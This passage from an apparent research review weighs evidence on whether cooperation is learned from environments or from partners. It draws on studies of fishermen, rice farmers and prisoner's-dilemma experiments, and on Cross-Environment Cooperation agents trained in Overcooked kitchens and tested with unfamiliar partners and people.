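*Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies* (2013), by the same economists, compared how willing lake and sea fishermen were to compete. As Gneezy and colleagues summarise it, lake fishermen were more willing to compete as individuals, though not in teams, and this difference emerged with work experience. That favours learning, because if competitive people had simply ended up at the lake, beginners should already have differed. However, the most competitive people may have gradually quit crew fishing, which would produce the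 same pattern. Competitive people can also be generous, so a change in competitiveness need not mean a change in cooperation. *Ode to the Sea* reports no such change in cooperation over the years, and every sea fisherman in that study had already worked in a team for at least two years.

Fishing at sea rather than on a lake changes both what a person gains from cooperation and how much time he spends with other people. Lake fishermen work mostly alone, while sea fishermen work in crews. The study doesn't show which of these differences matters, but it suggests that meeting many different partners isn't necessary, because the sea fishermen usually worked with the same few people and were still more generous to outsiders.

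### Sharing the catch in Toyama Bay

A Japanese fishing community comes closer to separating the effect of incentives from the effect of working with other people. In Shinminato, on Toyama Bay, twelve boats fish for glass shrimp, each with a skipper and three or four crew, and nearly all divide a boat's income in the same traditional way. Seven of the boats have pooled their income and running costs since the 1960s, while the other five each keep what they earn. Both groups work in crews of about the same size, but those who pool have less reason to compete with other boats.

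Carpenter and Seki (2006), in *Competitive Work Environments and Social Preferences*, ran a ten-round public goods game with 27 people from these two groups, as well as 12 fish traders, 12 staff of the local fishing cooperative and 26 students. The traders bid against one another at auction, while the staff earn fixed wages. Each player received ten 50-yen coins per round, and each coin a player contributed paid half a coin to each of the four group members. After the fifth round, players could also pay 10 yen to send their group an unhappy face.

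| Group | Competition at work | Average contribution, out of 10 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative staff | Low | 6.46 |
| Traders | High | 5.56 |
| Fishermen who pool | Medium | 5.14 |
| Fishermen who do not pool | High | 4.59 |
| Students | Not ranked | 3.15 |

Carpenter and Seki expected workers who compete more to contribute less. The staff and the two groups of fishermen fit this pattern, but the traders, who have a reputation for fierce competition, gave more than the fishermen who pool. The comparison between the two groups of fishermen is the most informative because their work is otherwise so similar. Those who pool gave only about half a coin more per round, and the difference is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the same people having played all ten rounds. With so few fishermen, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, this comparison, in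 which incentives differ but the amount of teamwork does not, provides only weak evidence that incentives affect cooperation.

Workers' views of their colleagues predicted contributions better. Among fishermen who did not pool, 69 percent called other fishermen competitors, compared with 14 percent of those who did. Across all groups, people who saw their colleagues as competitors or strangers gave about 1.5 coins less than those who saw them as friends or family. But Carpenter and Seki asked about this after the game, so people whose group had just contributed little may have been more likely to call the others competitors.

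Carpenter and Seki have a better answer to the worry that people choose jobs to suit their character, because most skippers keep whichever arrangement their fathers used and most traders also came into the work through family. Among fishermen who did not pool, contributions were about 0.12 coins lower for each additional year on the job, while other workers' contributions hardly changed with experience. This looks like learning, but the study compared newer and more experienced workers at one moment and did not follow them over time. Carpenter and Seki also had to leave age out of this analysis because it was so closely tied to experience.

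Another limitation of the game is that everyone played only with people from their own line of work, so a staff member's large contribution may reflect confidence in the other staff more than a general readiness to give. Carpenter and Seki acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the differences. They would have had to mix the groups to find out whether it did.

### Rice and wheat

Farmers who grow rice in flooded fields have to share irrigation channels and put in about twice as much labour as wheat farmers, so they often exchange work with neighbours. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm argues that this is why China's rice-growing south is more collectivistic than its wheat-growing north, meaning that southerners attach more importance to close relationships and the duties that come with them. The two regions also differ in climate and history, which makes the claim hard to test.

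The Chinese government unintentionally set up a better comparison in the 1950s, when it founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in the north. One was low enough beside the Yellow River to flood its fields for rice, while most of the other was too high to irrigate cheaply and grew wheat. The government sent veterans, ordinary citizens and urban youth to both, apparently without considering which crops they knew how to grow. Talhelm and Dong tested 234 farmers there for *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (2024). Most had grown up on the farms, and only one had been born in a province that mainly grew rice.

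None of Talhelm and Dong's three tests was a cooperation game. In the first, farmers drew circles for themselves and their family members, and rice farmers drew their own circles smaller, relative to their family members' circles, than the other farmers did. The second asked which of two things belongs with a third, such as whether a rabbit goes with a carrot or a cat. Rice farmers more often paired things by relationship (rabbit and carrot) than by category (rabbit and cat) compared with the other farmers, but only after Talhelm and Dong adjusted for factors such as age and mothers' schooling.

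The third test comes closest to measuring cooperation. Farmers imagined business deals in which a friend or a stranger was honest or lied, and said how much they would pay to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured the friend by a wider margin, mainly because they punished the dishonest stranger more harshly. Paying to punish a liar can help a group sustain cooperation, but this test measured how differently people treat friends and strangers. Talhelm and Dong stress that collectivism does not mean being kind to everyone. So the study is fairly good evidence that farming changes how people think about relationships, but no evidence that farming makes them more generous to strangers.

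The study's most useful result for the question of learning is that rice-farm workers who had grown no rice that season answered much like those who had. Because of a water shortage, the farm has moved about a third of its farmers to dry crops each year since 2000. The differences between the two farms therefore don't depend on what a person did recently. They could come from many earlier years of growing rice, or from living among people who do. Since the study compares only two farms, any other lasting difference between them could matter. Talhelm and Dong also did not measure how often farmers worked with neighbours or how many neighbours they worked with.

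*Rice Farming and the Origins of Cooperative Behaviour* (Zhou, Alysandratos and Naef, 2023) measured cooperation, but nobody had assigned its participants to a farm. They were university students recruited in two rice provinces and two others, who played eight rounds of a public goods game, then eight more in which they could punish one another. Students from rice areas contributed more in both parts and were more willing to punish free-riders. The result held when Zhou and colleagues predicted where people grow rice from how well the soil suits it, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because cooperative communities chose to grow rice.

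These students were not farmers, so any effect of rice farming on them must have come through their families and communities. The Brazilian women, by contrast, seemed unaffected by the work going on around them. One possible reason for the difference is that the two rice provinces have grown paddy rice since the Song dynasty, about a thousand years ago, which leaves many generations for work habits to become part of how people raise their children.

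### From repeated games to strangers

In the laboratory, researchers can randomly assign each group of players to an environment. *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 units, and mutual defection paid each 1. After every round, the pair played again with probability $\delta$, and otherwise each player moved on to a new partner.

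A selfish player has reason to cooperate if defecting now would cost more in later rounds than it gains at once. Suppose a partner responds to a defection by never cooperating again. The defector then loses $4-1=3$ units in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. With an immediate gain of $g$, cooperation can pay if

$$g \le 3\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

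In the cooperative condition, $g$ was 1 and $\delta$ was 7/8, so the possible loss was 21 units. In the uncooperative condition, $g$ was 2 and $\delta$ was 1/8, so the possible loss was about 0.43 units and defection was always the better choice. As planned, most players came to cooperate in the first condition and to defect in the second.

The 96 participants then played several anonymous games, each only once. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative condition gave away 22.7 percent of their money, and people from the uncooperative condition gave 9.5 percent. In the trust game, the two groups returned 33.7 and 22.1 percent, respectively. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group did not enter these games richer. In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative condition also paid more to punish selfish players who had not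 harmed them.

Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the dictator game online with 237 people, whose gifts went to strangers who had not taken part in the first stage. This addressed the possibility that participants might have been generous because they thought recipients who had been through the same first stage were nice people. The cooperative group gave 27.4 percent and the other group 16.5 percent. This is the clearest evidence that a setting that rewards cooperation can affect giving even when giving earns nothing. Each person had practised under a single set of rules, so the effect came from the structure of the environment and did not require variety.

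It is less clear whether the cooperative condition made anyone more generous than before, because neither experiment included a group that skipped the first stage. Among students, giving 22.7 percent is ordinary and giving 9.5 percent is low, so most of the difference between the groups may have come from the uncooperative condition teaching people to be selfish. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans without such training would resemble the cooperative group.

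*Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (Cheng and Zhao, 2025) found that people who had first played in continuous time later cooperated more in separate rounds. Playing in separate rounds first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time. However, both stages were repeated games, so the later cooperation could have been self-interested.

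Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) found that how much people gave in a dictator game was correlated with how they played repeated games that were likely to end soon, but not with how they played games that were likely to continue. When a game is likely enough to continue, selfish and generous people both have good reason to cooperate.

A related experiment also found the effect on giving. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 people play a repeated public goods game with or without a central authority that punished low contributors. Those who played under the authority later gave more in a dictator game. They were not directly more willing to punish selfishness, so that part of the earlier result seems less certain. Rand is an author of both papers, so a direct replication by an independent team would be useful.

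Other experiments have been less encouraging. In one that Peysakhovich and Rand discuss, Bohnet and Huck found that playing repeatedly with the same partner made no difference to trust in later one-shot games. Peysakhovich and Rand also cite two studies in which researchers changed the rules so that cooperation no longer paid. Cooperation was somewhat higher at first but soon fell to a very low level. They reply that the institutions of daily life constantly reinforce the habits they teach, which a short experiment cannot do. That is plausible and would help explain why fishermen's habits last, but it also implies that the habits might fade if the work changed.

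They think the effect arises because people intuitively carry a rule of thumb from one game to the next unless they stop to think. In the first experiment, the effect was clear among the 65 people who missed at least one of three trick questions, but not among the 31 who answered all of them correctly. The wider evidence for this explanation is mixed, with some studies finding that people cooperate more when rushed and others finding no effect (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017).

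Although participants were randomly assigned, the two conditions also differed in the partners people met. In the first experiment, both groups played about 50 rounds, but people in the cooperative condition had 10 partners and people in the other condition had 45. The cooperative group, which was later more generous, therefore spent longer with each partner, and it also received much more cooperation. Its later generosity could come from learning that cooperation was to its advantage, or from being treated well. To separate these explanations, a researcher could pair everyone with computer players that cooperate equally often in both conditions, keep the number of partners the same, and change only the payoffs.

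## Training one agent on many environments

The human studies are hard to interpret because people whose work or game rewarded cooperation also tended to meet more cooperative partners. With artificial agents, a researcher can keep the partner the same and change only the environment. Jha and colleagues did this with Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which trains an agent by self-play on many randomly generated layouts. A CEC agent practises only with a copy of itself, so if it later works well with new partners, a variety of training partners can't be the reason.

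CEC tests whether agents become better at coordinating when they have to do it in many environments. This differs from the idea the fishing villages support, because CEC changes the variety of environments but not their structure.

### Moving the green squares

Jha and colleagues began with the two-square game, which they call the Dual Destination game, on a five-by-five grid. An agent trained by ordinary self-play settles on a fixed habit in this game, and two agents with clashing habits head for the same square.

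Fictitious Co-Play, the form of population-based training that Jha and colleagues used, can teach an agent to take whichever square its partner leaves free. But these agents were trained on only one grid. On that grid, "go to the free green square" and "go to the top cell or the bottom cell, whichever is free" earn the same reward, so training does not favor the more general strategy. When Jha and colleagues moved the squares and the starting positions, the agents failed, even though the rules of the game had not changed.

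CEC agents trained with random squares and starting positions, but never on the original arrangement, which Jha and colleagues kept for testing. On that arrangement, a pair that coordinates perfectly needs three steps to reach the squares, at a cost of one point each, and then earns a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps. As a share of the 200 points it would earn by starting on the squares, its score is

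$$\frac{3\times(-1)+97\times 2}{200}=\frac{191}{200}=0.955 .$$

CEC agents from separate training runs scored 0.931 together, with a standard error of 0.013. The shortfall equals the loss from arriving about a step and a half late. The CEC agents outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained on this arrangement. On 100 new random arrangements, the CEC agents scored 0.966. Scores there can exceed 0.955 because random placement often puts agents closer to the squares.

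Self-play on many layouts doesn't reward adapting to a partner, so it isn't obvious why this works. Jha and colleagues think that agents learn the structure of the task from varied layouts. The geometry of the game suggests a more specific explanation. On most random layouts, the agents are at unequal distances from the squares, so one way of dividing the squares is faster than the other. Every training run rewards the faster division, so agents trained separately will usually agree on it.

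The original arrangement is harder because both divisions are equally fast. But the tie disappears as soon as one agent steps towards the upper square and the other doesn't. If the other agent keeps choosing the fastest division from their current positions, it will then go to the lower square. Random starting positions in training have already given it practice in situations like this, including many that its own habits would never have led to. It can therefore appear to adapt to its partner when it is only solving the current layout. Jha and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for how an agent can coordinate well with unfamiliar partners without having met any before.

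CEC agents also scored highest in two harder versions of the game. When agents could see only the nine cells around them, CEC agents scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.61 for population-based training and 0.03 for ordinary self-play. In the other version, the grid had a pair of pink squares as well as the green pair, and agents scored by occupying either pair. This raised the number of equally good plans on the original arrangement from two to four. On that arrangement, the CEC agents' score fell to 0.404, compared with 0.251 for population-based training and 0.083 for self-play. On new layouts, CEC agents scored 0.446, and the other two methods scored almost nothing.

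The score was less than half what it was in the simpler game, though Jha and colleagues call the drop slight. A CEC agent still beats the alternatives, but it apparently has much more trouble matching a stranger's choice when there are more plans to choose from, and real tasks usually allow more than four good ones.

CEC also required the agent's network to have a memory of earlier steps. Without one, an agent in the simpler game still had a negative score after 300 million steps of training. Jha and colleagues included the memory so that agents could adjust to a partner during a game. But the agents without memory failed even when paired with copies of themselves. The result therefore shows that memory helped agents learn the task at all, but it provides little evidence about whether they used it to adjust to their partners.

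### A program that builds kitchens

The main experiments use Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the simplified version that researchers now use. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever it faces. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points.

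Earlier research mostly used five hand-made kitchens. In Counter Circuit, a corridor runs around a central counter, so cooks can circle it in either direction or pass onions across it. Coordination Ring is a tighter loop, and Cramped Room is a single small space. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, a barrier keeps each cook in one half of the kitchen.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that turns these five kitchens into a very large number of new ones:

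1. It picks one of the five at random and removes everything except the walls and the floor.
2. It puts an onion pile, a dish pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that a cook can reach, so that the kitchen is never impossible.
3. It adds another of each on any walls that are still free.
4. It places the two cooks at random, one in each half if the kitchen has a barrier.
5. Half the time, it turns the whole kitchen by 90 degrees.
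6. It compares the result with the kitchens reserved for testing and starts again if the objects are in the same places.

This procedure can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens. Even if every game in an agent's 3 billion training steps had used a new kitchen and lasted only 100 steps, the agent would have trained in 30 million kitchens, fewer than one in a billion of those possible. So an agent can't succeed by memorising a route through each kitchen.

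There are many kitchens, but they share only five wall layouts, the same five as the kitchens that Jha and colleagues later used as tests. When a CEC agent enters Counter Circuit for the first time, it has already spent about a fifth of its training on the same floor plan, so only the positions of the objects are new to it.

Training on many kitchens is not enough on its own to make agents generalise. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) also trained agents on generated kitchens, using algorithms that choose which layouts to practise on next. It then tested them in human-designed kitchens with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Only one combination of algorithm and network generalised even partially. Jha and colleagues point out that this study's generator could produce kitchens where no soup can be made. That may explain why its results differ from CEC's, but the two studies also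 used different networks and training methods, so the cause is uncertain. At the least, CEC's success depends on details of how the environments are made and how the agent learns from them.

### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with three methods that train a separate agent for each kitchen: ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner's actions are partly random. They trained six agents of each type and tested them in cross-play. The test in the five classic kitchens gives the other methods an advantage, because their agents had already trained in the test kitchen and only had to adapt to a new partner, while both the kitchen and the partner were new to CEC agents.

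CEC still had the highest average of the four methods, at 130.5 points, or between six and seven soups. Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the CEC agents with another 100 million steps of self-play in one of the test kitchens, which raised the average further. Either the original or the fine-tuned CEC agents did best in four of the five kitchens.

This is the most important result for the environment view. If agents needed practice with varied partners to cooperate with strangers, those trained only with copies of themselves should have done worse than those trained with a pool of partners, especially in a kitchen where only the pool-trained agents had trained.

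The test on 100 newly generated kitchens is weaker evidence, although its results look much more dramatic. The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero in every kitchen, while CEC agents still made soup. The fine-tuned agents averaged 41.7 points, about two soups, and the original CEC agents scored higher, so specialising in one kitchen had reduced the fine-tuned agents' general ability.

Jha and colleagues use the zeros to argue that training in a single kitchen doesn't produce general cooperation, but the zeros show only that the agent's cooking doesn't transfer to new layouts. An agent that has learned to walk to the third cell from the left and press a button can't make soup in a rearranged kitchen with anyone, including its own copy, so its score there doesn't measure how it handles new partners. A fair comparison of how well two agents handle partners requires a kitchen where both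 can cook.

An independent group's results help separate the two abilities. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained CEC as one of the methods they compared with their own, using the published code and again training for 3 billion steps. They trained ten agents with each method and reported how well each agent did with a copy of itself and with agents from other runs of the same method.

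| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, stranger | CEC, own copy | CEC, stranger | Fictitious Co-Play, stranger | E3T, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 | 107 | 38 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 | 166 | 98 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 | 227 | 165 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 | 140 | 105 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 283 | 251 | 479 | 226 |

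When paired with copies of themselves, CEC agents made less soup than agents trained by self-play only in the kitchen being tested. When paired with strangers, CEC agents lost 1 to 37 percent of their score, while the single-kitchen agents lost 80 percent or more in three of the five kitchens. So training on many kitchens seems to make self-play agents much less dependent on a familiar partner. This comparison is better evidence than the zero scores, because both kinds of agent could cook in these kitchens.

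However, the rerun doesn't support the claim that varied environments work better than varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play beat CEC with strangers in four of the five kitchens and averaged 224 points to CEC's 156. It is unclear why the two groups got different results. Kang and colleagues trained their single-kitchen agents for 30 million steps instead of 3 billion. They also gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random, 0.01 instead of 0.005, and the Hanabi experiments showed that this setting can greatly affect how agents play with strangers. Neither group varied these settings to see which mattered. For now, whether CEC beats Fictitious Co-Play in a kitchen where only Fictitious Co-Play has practised seems to depend on how each is trained.

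CEC's other advantage is that one agent can work in many kitchens. In the rerun, training a CEC agent took about 44 hours, while training a Fictitious Co-Play agent took a little over three hours per kitchen, including the time to train its pool of partners. At that rate, CEC takes less training time in total from about fourteen kitchens on. A designer who knows exactly where an agent will work may reasonably prefer to vary its partners. Without that knowledge, the designer has little choice but to vary the kitchens.

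### Adapting or sharing the same habits

High cross-play scores may mean only that all the runs learned the same habits, such as always walking clockwise. Training on varied kitchens could make this more likely, because it rewards efficient rules that every run would probably discover.

Jha and colleagues recognised the problem and paired agents trained by different methods, so that CEC agents worked with partners from self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. There was no reason to expect these partners to share the CEC agents' habits. In the five classic kitchens, CEC agents did about as well with them as agents from population-based training did. Jha and colleagues conclude that CEC agents really adapt.

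They also used these scores in an evolutionary model, in which a population of players chooses among training methods and methods that score well become more common. If $x_i$ is the share of players using method $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the average score when method $i$ plays with method $j$, the standard form of this model is

$$\dot{x}_i=x_i\left[\sum_j A_{ij}x_j-\sum_{k,j}x_kA_{kj}x_j\right].$$

The first sum is method $i$'s average score against the current population, and the second is the average score of the whole population, so a method spreads when it scores above average. The population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version on both the five classic kitchens and the 100 new ones.

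This adds less than it seems to, because when partners share a score, a method can take over by doing well with itself, even if it does badly with every other method. Suppose method A scores 10 with itself, method B scores 6 with itself, and the two score only 2 together. Method A spreads whenever more than a third of the population already uses it, despite its low score with B. For the 100 new kitchens, the outcome was close to inevitable because the main rivals scored zero. The model therefore can't be used to distinguish adaptation from shared habits, and the real evidence is the scores between different methods.

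Those scores suggest that CEC agents and agents that practised with varied partners are about equally good at working with partners whose habits they don't share. That is impressive for CEC agents, each trained only with itself, but it doesn't show that environment variety teaches adaptation better than partner variety does.

In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent learned to walk clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work. Another learned to walk anticlockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more, and the two struggled to work together. Jha and colleagues found a CEC agent that could work with both. The self-play agents followed fixed routes and used at most one pot, while the CEC agent moved around the whole kitchen and spent most of its time near the pots, onions, dishes and serving point.

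If an agent visits every part of the kitchen, a partner who walks the other way is less likely to push it into a spot where it has never had to act. This fits the explanation from the Dual Destination game, where random starts prepared the agent for positions that its own habits would have avoided. Jha and colleagues note, however, that visiting every part of the kitchen doesn't prove that an agent can adapt, since an agent that moved at random would do the same.

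CEC doesn't remove conventions entirely. In the rerun, CEC agents lost more than a third of their score in Counter Circuit when they changed partners, and Zhang and colleagues also found that separate CEC runs still form different conventions. Counter Circuit has more plans that work equally well than most of the other kitchens do, and CEC's cross-play score also rose more slowly there during training. Jha and colleagues stopped training at 3 billion steps because of cost and time, while scores were still improving, so longer training might narrow the gap.

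### Eighty people in two kitchens

An agent that scores well with other programs may still score badly with people, who may be slower, less skilled or unpredictable. Jha and colleagues therefore recruited 80 people online and assigned 40 to Counter Circuit and 40 to Coordination Ring, which they considered the two hardest kitchens. Each person played several 200-step games, each with a different type of agent, in random order. After every game, the player answered seven questions about the partner, such as how well it adapted and how frustrating it was.

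CEC and its fine-tuned version scored higher with people than ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play did. CEC's lead over Fictitious Co-Play was statistically significant (p < 0.001), even though the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in the test kitchen and the CEC agents had not. But E3T, which also trained only in that kitchen, scored higher than either version of CEC.

By contrast, people rated CEC as the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable partner, and the least frustrating. It also bumped into people least often. The fine-tuned version, which had some practice in the test kitchen, had significantly better ratings than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues report no such test comparing the original CEC agents with E3T, so the evidence from ratings is firmest for the fine-tuned agents.

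Jha and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.87 for the seven questions, a measure of how closely the answers move together. They take this as a sign that the ratings are reliable. It also suggests that the questions largely measure how much people liked the partner, so doing well on all seven is closer to one success than to seven.

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC scored lower than E3T because it goes along with what a person is doing, even when the plan is poor, whereas E3T concentrates on making soup. That would explain why people liked CEC more but scored lower with it. Unfamiliarity with the kitchen may also have lowered the original CEC agents' scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned agents had practised there and still scored lower than E3T.

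Which result matters more depends on what the agent is for. People will probably switch off a household robot that irritates them, even if it cooks quickly. In an emergency room, most people would accept some irritation for a better result. The human scores count against the claim that environment variety can replace everything else, because the best method in a known kitchen was trained only in that kitchen. E3T isn't a pure case of partner variety either, because it trains the agent with a copy of itself that has random actions mixed in, rather than with a pool of partners.

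People also played with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen. These agents did badly, and people rated them the most frustrating. Like the results from the 100 generated kitchens, this shows how poorly agents trained in a single kitchen cope with a new layout. It isn't evidence that they are worse at dealing with people.

Jha and colleagues studied short games in two kitchens and included only fluent English speakers. They acknowledge that people from other cultures might play differently and judge their partners differently. Offers varied widely across the fifteen small-scale societies, which is good reason to take this concern seriously.

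### Is keeping out of the way a norm?

Jha and colleagues noticed that CEC agents were good at getting out of a person's way, even when this seemed to reduce their reward. They suggest the agents had learned a "general norm" that helps across many kitchens and partners. If so, varied environments would have produced something like the sharing customs of a whaling village.

However, the word "norm" covers two different things. The Hadza norm of sharing meat goes against a hunter's own interests, so the camp has to enforce it. Overcooked agents have no such conflict, because two cooks who block each other both lose time and reward. Even a completely selfish cook would step aside whenever that got the soup served sooner.

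Other researchers treat keeping clear of a partner as part of playing well. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes the task in Overcooked as dividing the work and not getting in each other's way. Kang and colleagues count collisions as a measure of failed coordination. In this report's terms, avoiding collisions is a cooperative skill.

Jha and colleagues could reply that CEC agents stepped aside even when it reduced the reward. This wasn't a sacrifice for the partner's benefit, because the reward belonged equally to both players. A likelier explanation is that giving way was usually the best choice in the kitchens where the agent trained, and the agent kept doing it in the few situations where it wasn't. People in the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments may have done something similar when they carried generous habits into a game where generosity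 earned nothing, although their habit cost them their own money.

The collision counts also have a simpler problem, which is that an agent that moves less or does less work will bump into people less often, and CEC's partners made fewer soups than E3T's. Kang and colleagues avoided this by dividing collisions by the number of soups delivered, in a study where 40 people played in all five classic kitchens. Their own method, which trains an agent in one kitchen at a time, produced the fewest collisions per soup. During training, the agent's partners lose points for going near certain randomly chosen positions, so they take unusual routes that the agent has to work around. An agent trained in a single kitchen can therefore learn to keep clear of people at least as well as CEC agents do, if its partners move in enough different ways.

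To test whether CEC produces more than skill, a researcher could reward each cook only for the soups it delivers. Stepping aside would then sometimes help the partner deliver a soup but lower the agent's own reward. If agents trained on many kitchens still gave way more than others, and kept doing so after further training with the new rewards, that would be evidence of a cooperative disposition. But giving way is an easy case, because both cooks can see what it means to be helpful. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* studies bargaining problems, in which several outcomes count as cooperative but each player prefers a different one. Because the cooks in Overcooked share a reward, that kind of disagreement can't arise in any of the $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens.

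## Evidence that people learn cooperation from those around them

Some neighbours share differently even though they live off the same land and use the same markets. If the environment alone determined how people share, these neighbours should share in much the same way, so their differences are the natural place to look for evidence that people learn cooperation from one another.

### Evoked and transmitted culture

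Some grasshoppers change colour to match their surroundings. They inherit the capacity to develop several colours, and the surroundings determine which one appears, without any learning from other grasshoppers. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that some differences between human groups arise in a similar way, and called this evoked culture. For example, people everywhere might tend to share widely when food comes in large, unpredictable windfalls.

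Transmitted culture is behaviour that people learn from others through imitation, teaching or correction. It can outlast the conditions that first made it useful. Groups that live in the same conditions should behave alike if their culture is evoked, but may differ if it is transmitted.

Social learning and incentives can both shape cooperation. People may copy their neighbours but drop habits that hurt them too much. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* gives a reason to doubt that people copy with little concern for their own payoffs, which is that more selective learners would probably outcompete such people over time. If so, people learn norms from one another, but incentives limit which norms spread.

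### How one environment can support several norms

Transmission matters most where the same environment can sustain more than one stable way of behaving. Take the four-player public goods game described earlier, where contributing all 10 units costs a player 6.25 units after the returns. Now suppose that every contributor later punishes each free-rider, perhaps through gossip or by refusing to help, and that this costs the free-rider 4 units. If $m$ of the other three players contribute, contributing pays when

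$$4m>6.25,$$

that is, when at least two of them contribute. If everyone contributes, a player who stops saves 6.25 units and loses 12. If nobody contributes, nobody punishes, and a player who starts simply loses 6.25. Both situations are stable, provided punishing is cheap enough that contributors keep doing it.

Henrich and colleagues argue that human groups have settled into many different equilibria of this kind, and that people evolved to learn whichever one they are born into. They think people come to value the local norm for its own sake, so someone who grows up with a norm of treating strangers fairly wants to treat them fairly. This desire would be a cooperative disposition whose immediate source is other people.

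The example also shows why it is hard to attribute cooperation to either the environment or the neighbours alone. The threat of punishment is an incentive like any other, but it exists only because of what the other players do.

### Neighbours who play differently

Researchers ran the ultimatum and public goods games in five Tsimane villages in Bolivia, at different distances from San Borja, the only market town. The best predictor of how people played was which village they came from. Neither the village's distance from town nor its population predicted how they played. A later study of nine Tsimane villages also found that the village mattered after controlling for size, distance and other differences. This is what one would expect if each village had its own norms, although an unmeasured feature of the villages could also explain it.

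The other local contrasts point in both directions.

| Neighbouring groups | Measure | Players deciding | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapuche and Huinca, Chile | Public goods contribution | 12 and 12 | 33% and 58% |
| Achuar and Quichua, Ecuador | Ultimatum offer | 14 and 15 | 43% and 25% |
| Largest Hadza camp and smaller camps, Tanzania | Ultimatum offer | 26 and 29 | 40% and 27% |
| Au and Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Ultimatum offer | 30 and 25 | 43% and 38% |
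| Resettled and other Shona, Zimbabwe | Ultimatum offer | 86 and 31 | 45% and 41% |
| Kazakhs and Torguuds, Mongolia | Ultimatum offer | 10 and 10 | 36% and 35% |

The Mapuche and the Huinca, as the Mapuche call other Chileans, have lived side by side and intermarried for at least a century. The gap between the two groups' contributions is large, but the sample is only 24 people, and a test comparing the two distributions gives p = 0.09. Their ways of life also differ somewhat, since the Mapuche farm and the Huinca live in town.

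The Hadza result is hard to interpret. Offers rose with camp size, and the largest camp was three times the size of the next largest. Because Hadza move freely between camps, the differences in offers can't come from separate upbringings. People may adopt the habits of whichever camp they join, but living among more people may also change which behavior benefits them. The effect was also inconsistent, since only women offered more in larger camps in the ultimatum game, and only men did in the dictator game.

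The last two pairs in the table favour the environment view. The Kazakhs and the Torguuds have very different cultures and histories, but they herd animals in the same region and made almost the same offers. Resettlement had broken up Shona families and given people new neighbours, yet resettled Shona played much like other Shona. The Au and Gnau speak mutually unintelligible languages but share the habit of rejecting offers of more than half. Since their villages are only 1.5 kilometres apart, they could have learned it from each other or developed it in response to similar conditions.

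Groups in the same landscape can also have different incentives because they organise themselves differently. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* compared 720 people in 36 villages and linked cooperation to how commonly women leave home when they marry, which affects how many relatives live nearby. In Kenya, the Rendille endorsed cooperating with the Samburu, a different people, more often than with another Rendille clan. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* attributes this to the Rendille's need to stay on good terms with a larger and militarily stronger neighbour. The Rendille may well learn this norm from their elders, but its content reflects their situation.

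### The Achuar and the Quichua

The closest evidence to a controlled comparison comes from Conambo, a village in the Ecuadorian Amazon where the Achuar and the Quichua farm the same forest and often marry each other. The anthropologist John Patton had them play an ultimatum game, pairing proposers and responders at random across both groups so that Achuar and Quichua proposers faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar still offered 18 percentage points more of the stake.

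Achuar and Quichua proposers may have had different beliefs about the chance of rejection. Achuar responders rejected 2 of 15 offers, and Quichua responders rejected none of 14. If proposers expected responders to behave like their own group, the Achuar had slightly more reason to avoid low offers. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in offers.

The gap suggests that a shared forest and a shared way of farming don't determine what people offer. But the Achuar and Quichua also share neighbours, so if people simply grew more like those they met, the two groups should have converged. The partner view can explain why they haven't only if people learn more from some neighbours, perhaps their own relatives and elders, than from others. That is plausible, but it means regular contact with people who behave differently isn't enough to change someone's norms.

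The livelihood indices may explain about half the gap, depending on one uncertain number. Both peoples live mainly as independent families, but the Achuar also rely on wider ties of kinship and alliance. In a manuscript of their study, Henrich and colleagues list the Achuar at 5 for payoffs to cooperation and the Quichua at 1. Their equation then predicts

$$0.261+0.021\times5+0.012\times2.5=0.396$$

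for the Achuar, or about 40 percent, against 31 percent for the Quichua. However, refitting the equation to the published averages reproduces the reported 47 percent of variance explained only if the Achuar also score 1. With a score of 5, the figure would be about 66 percent. If the correct score is 1, the predicted Achuar offer falls to 31 percent and the indices explain almost none of the gap.

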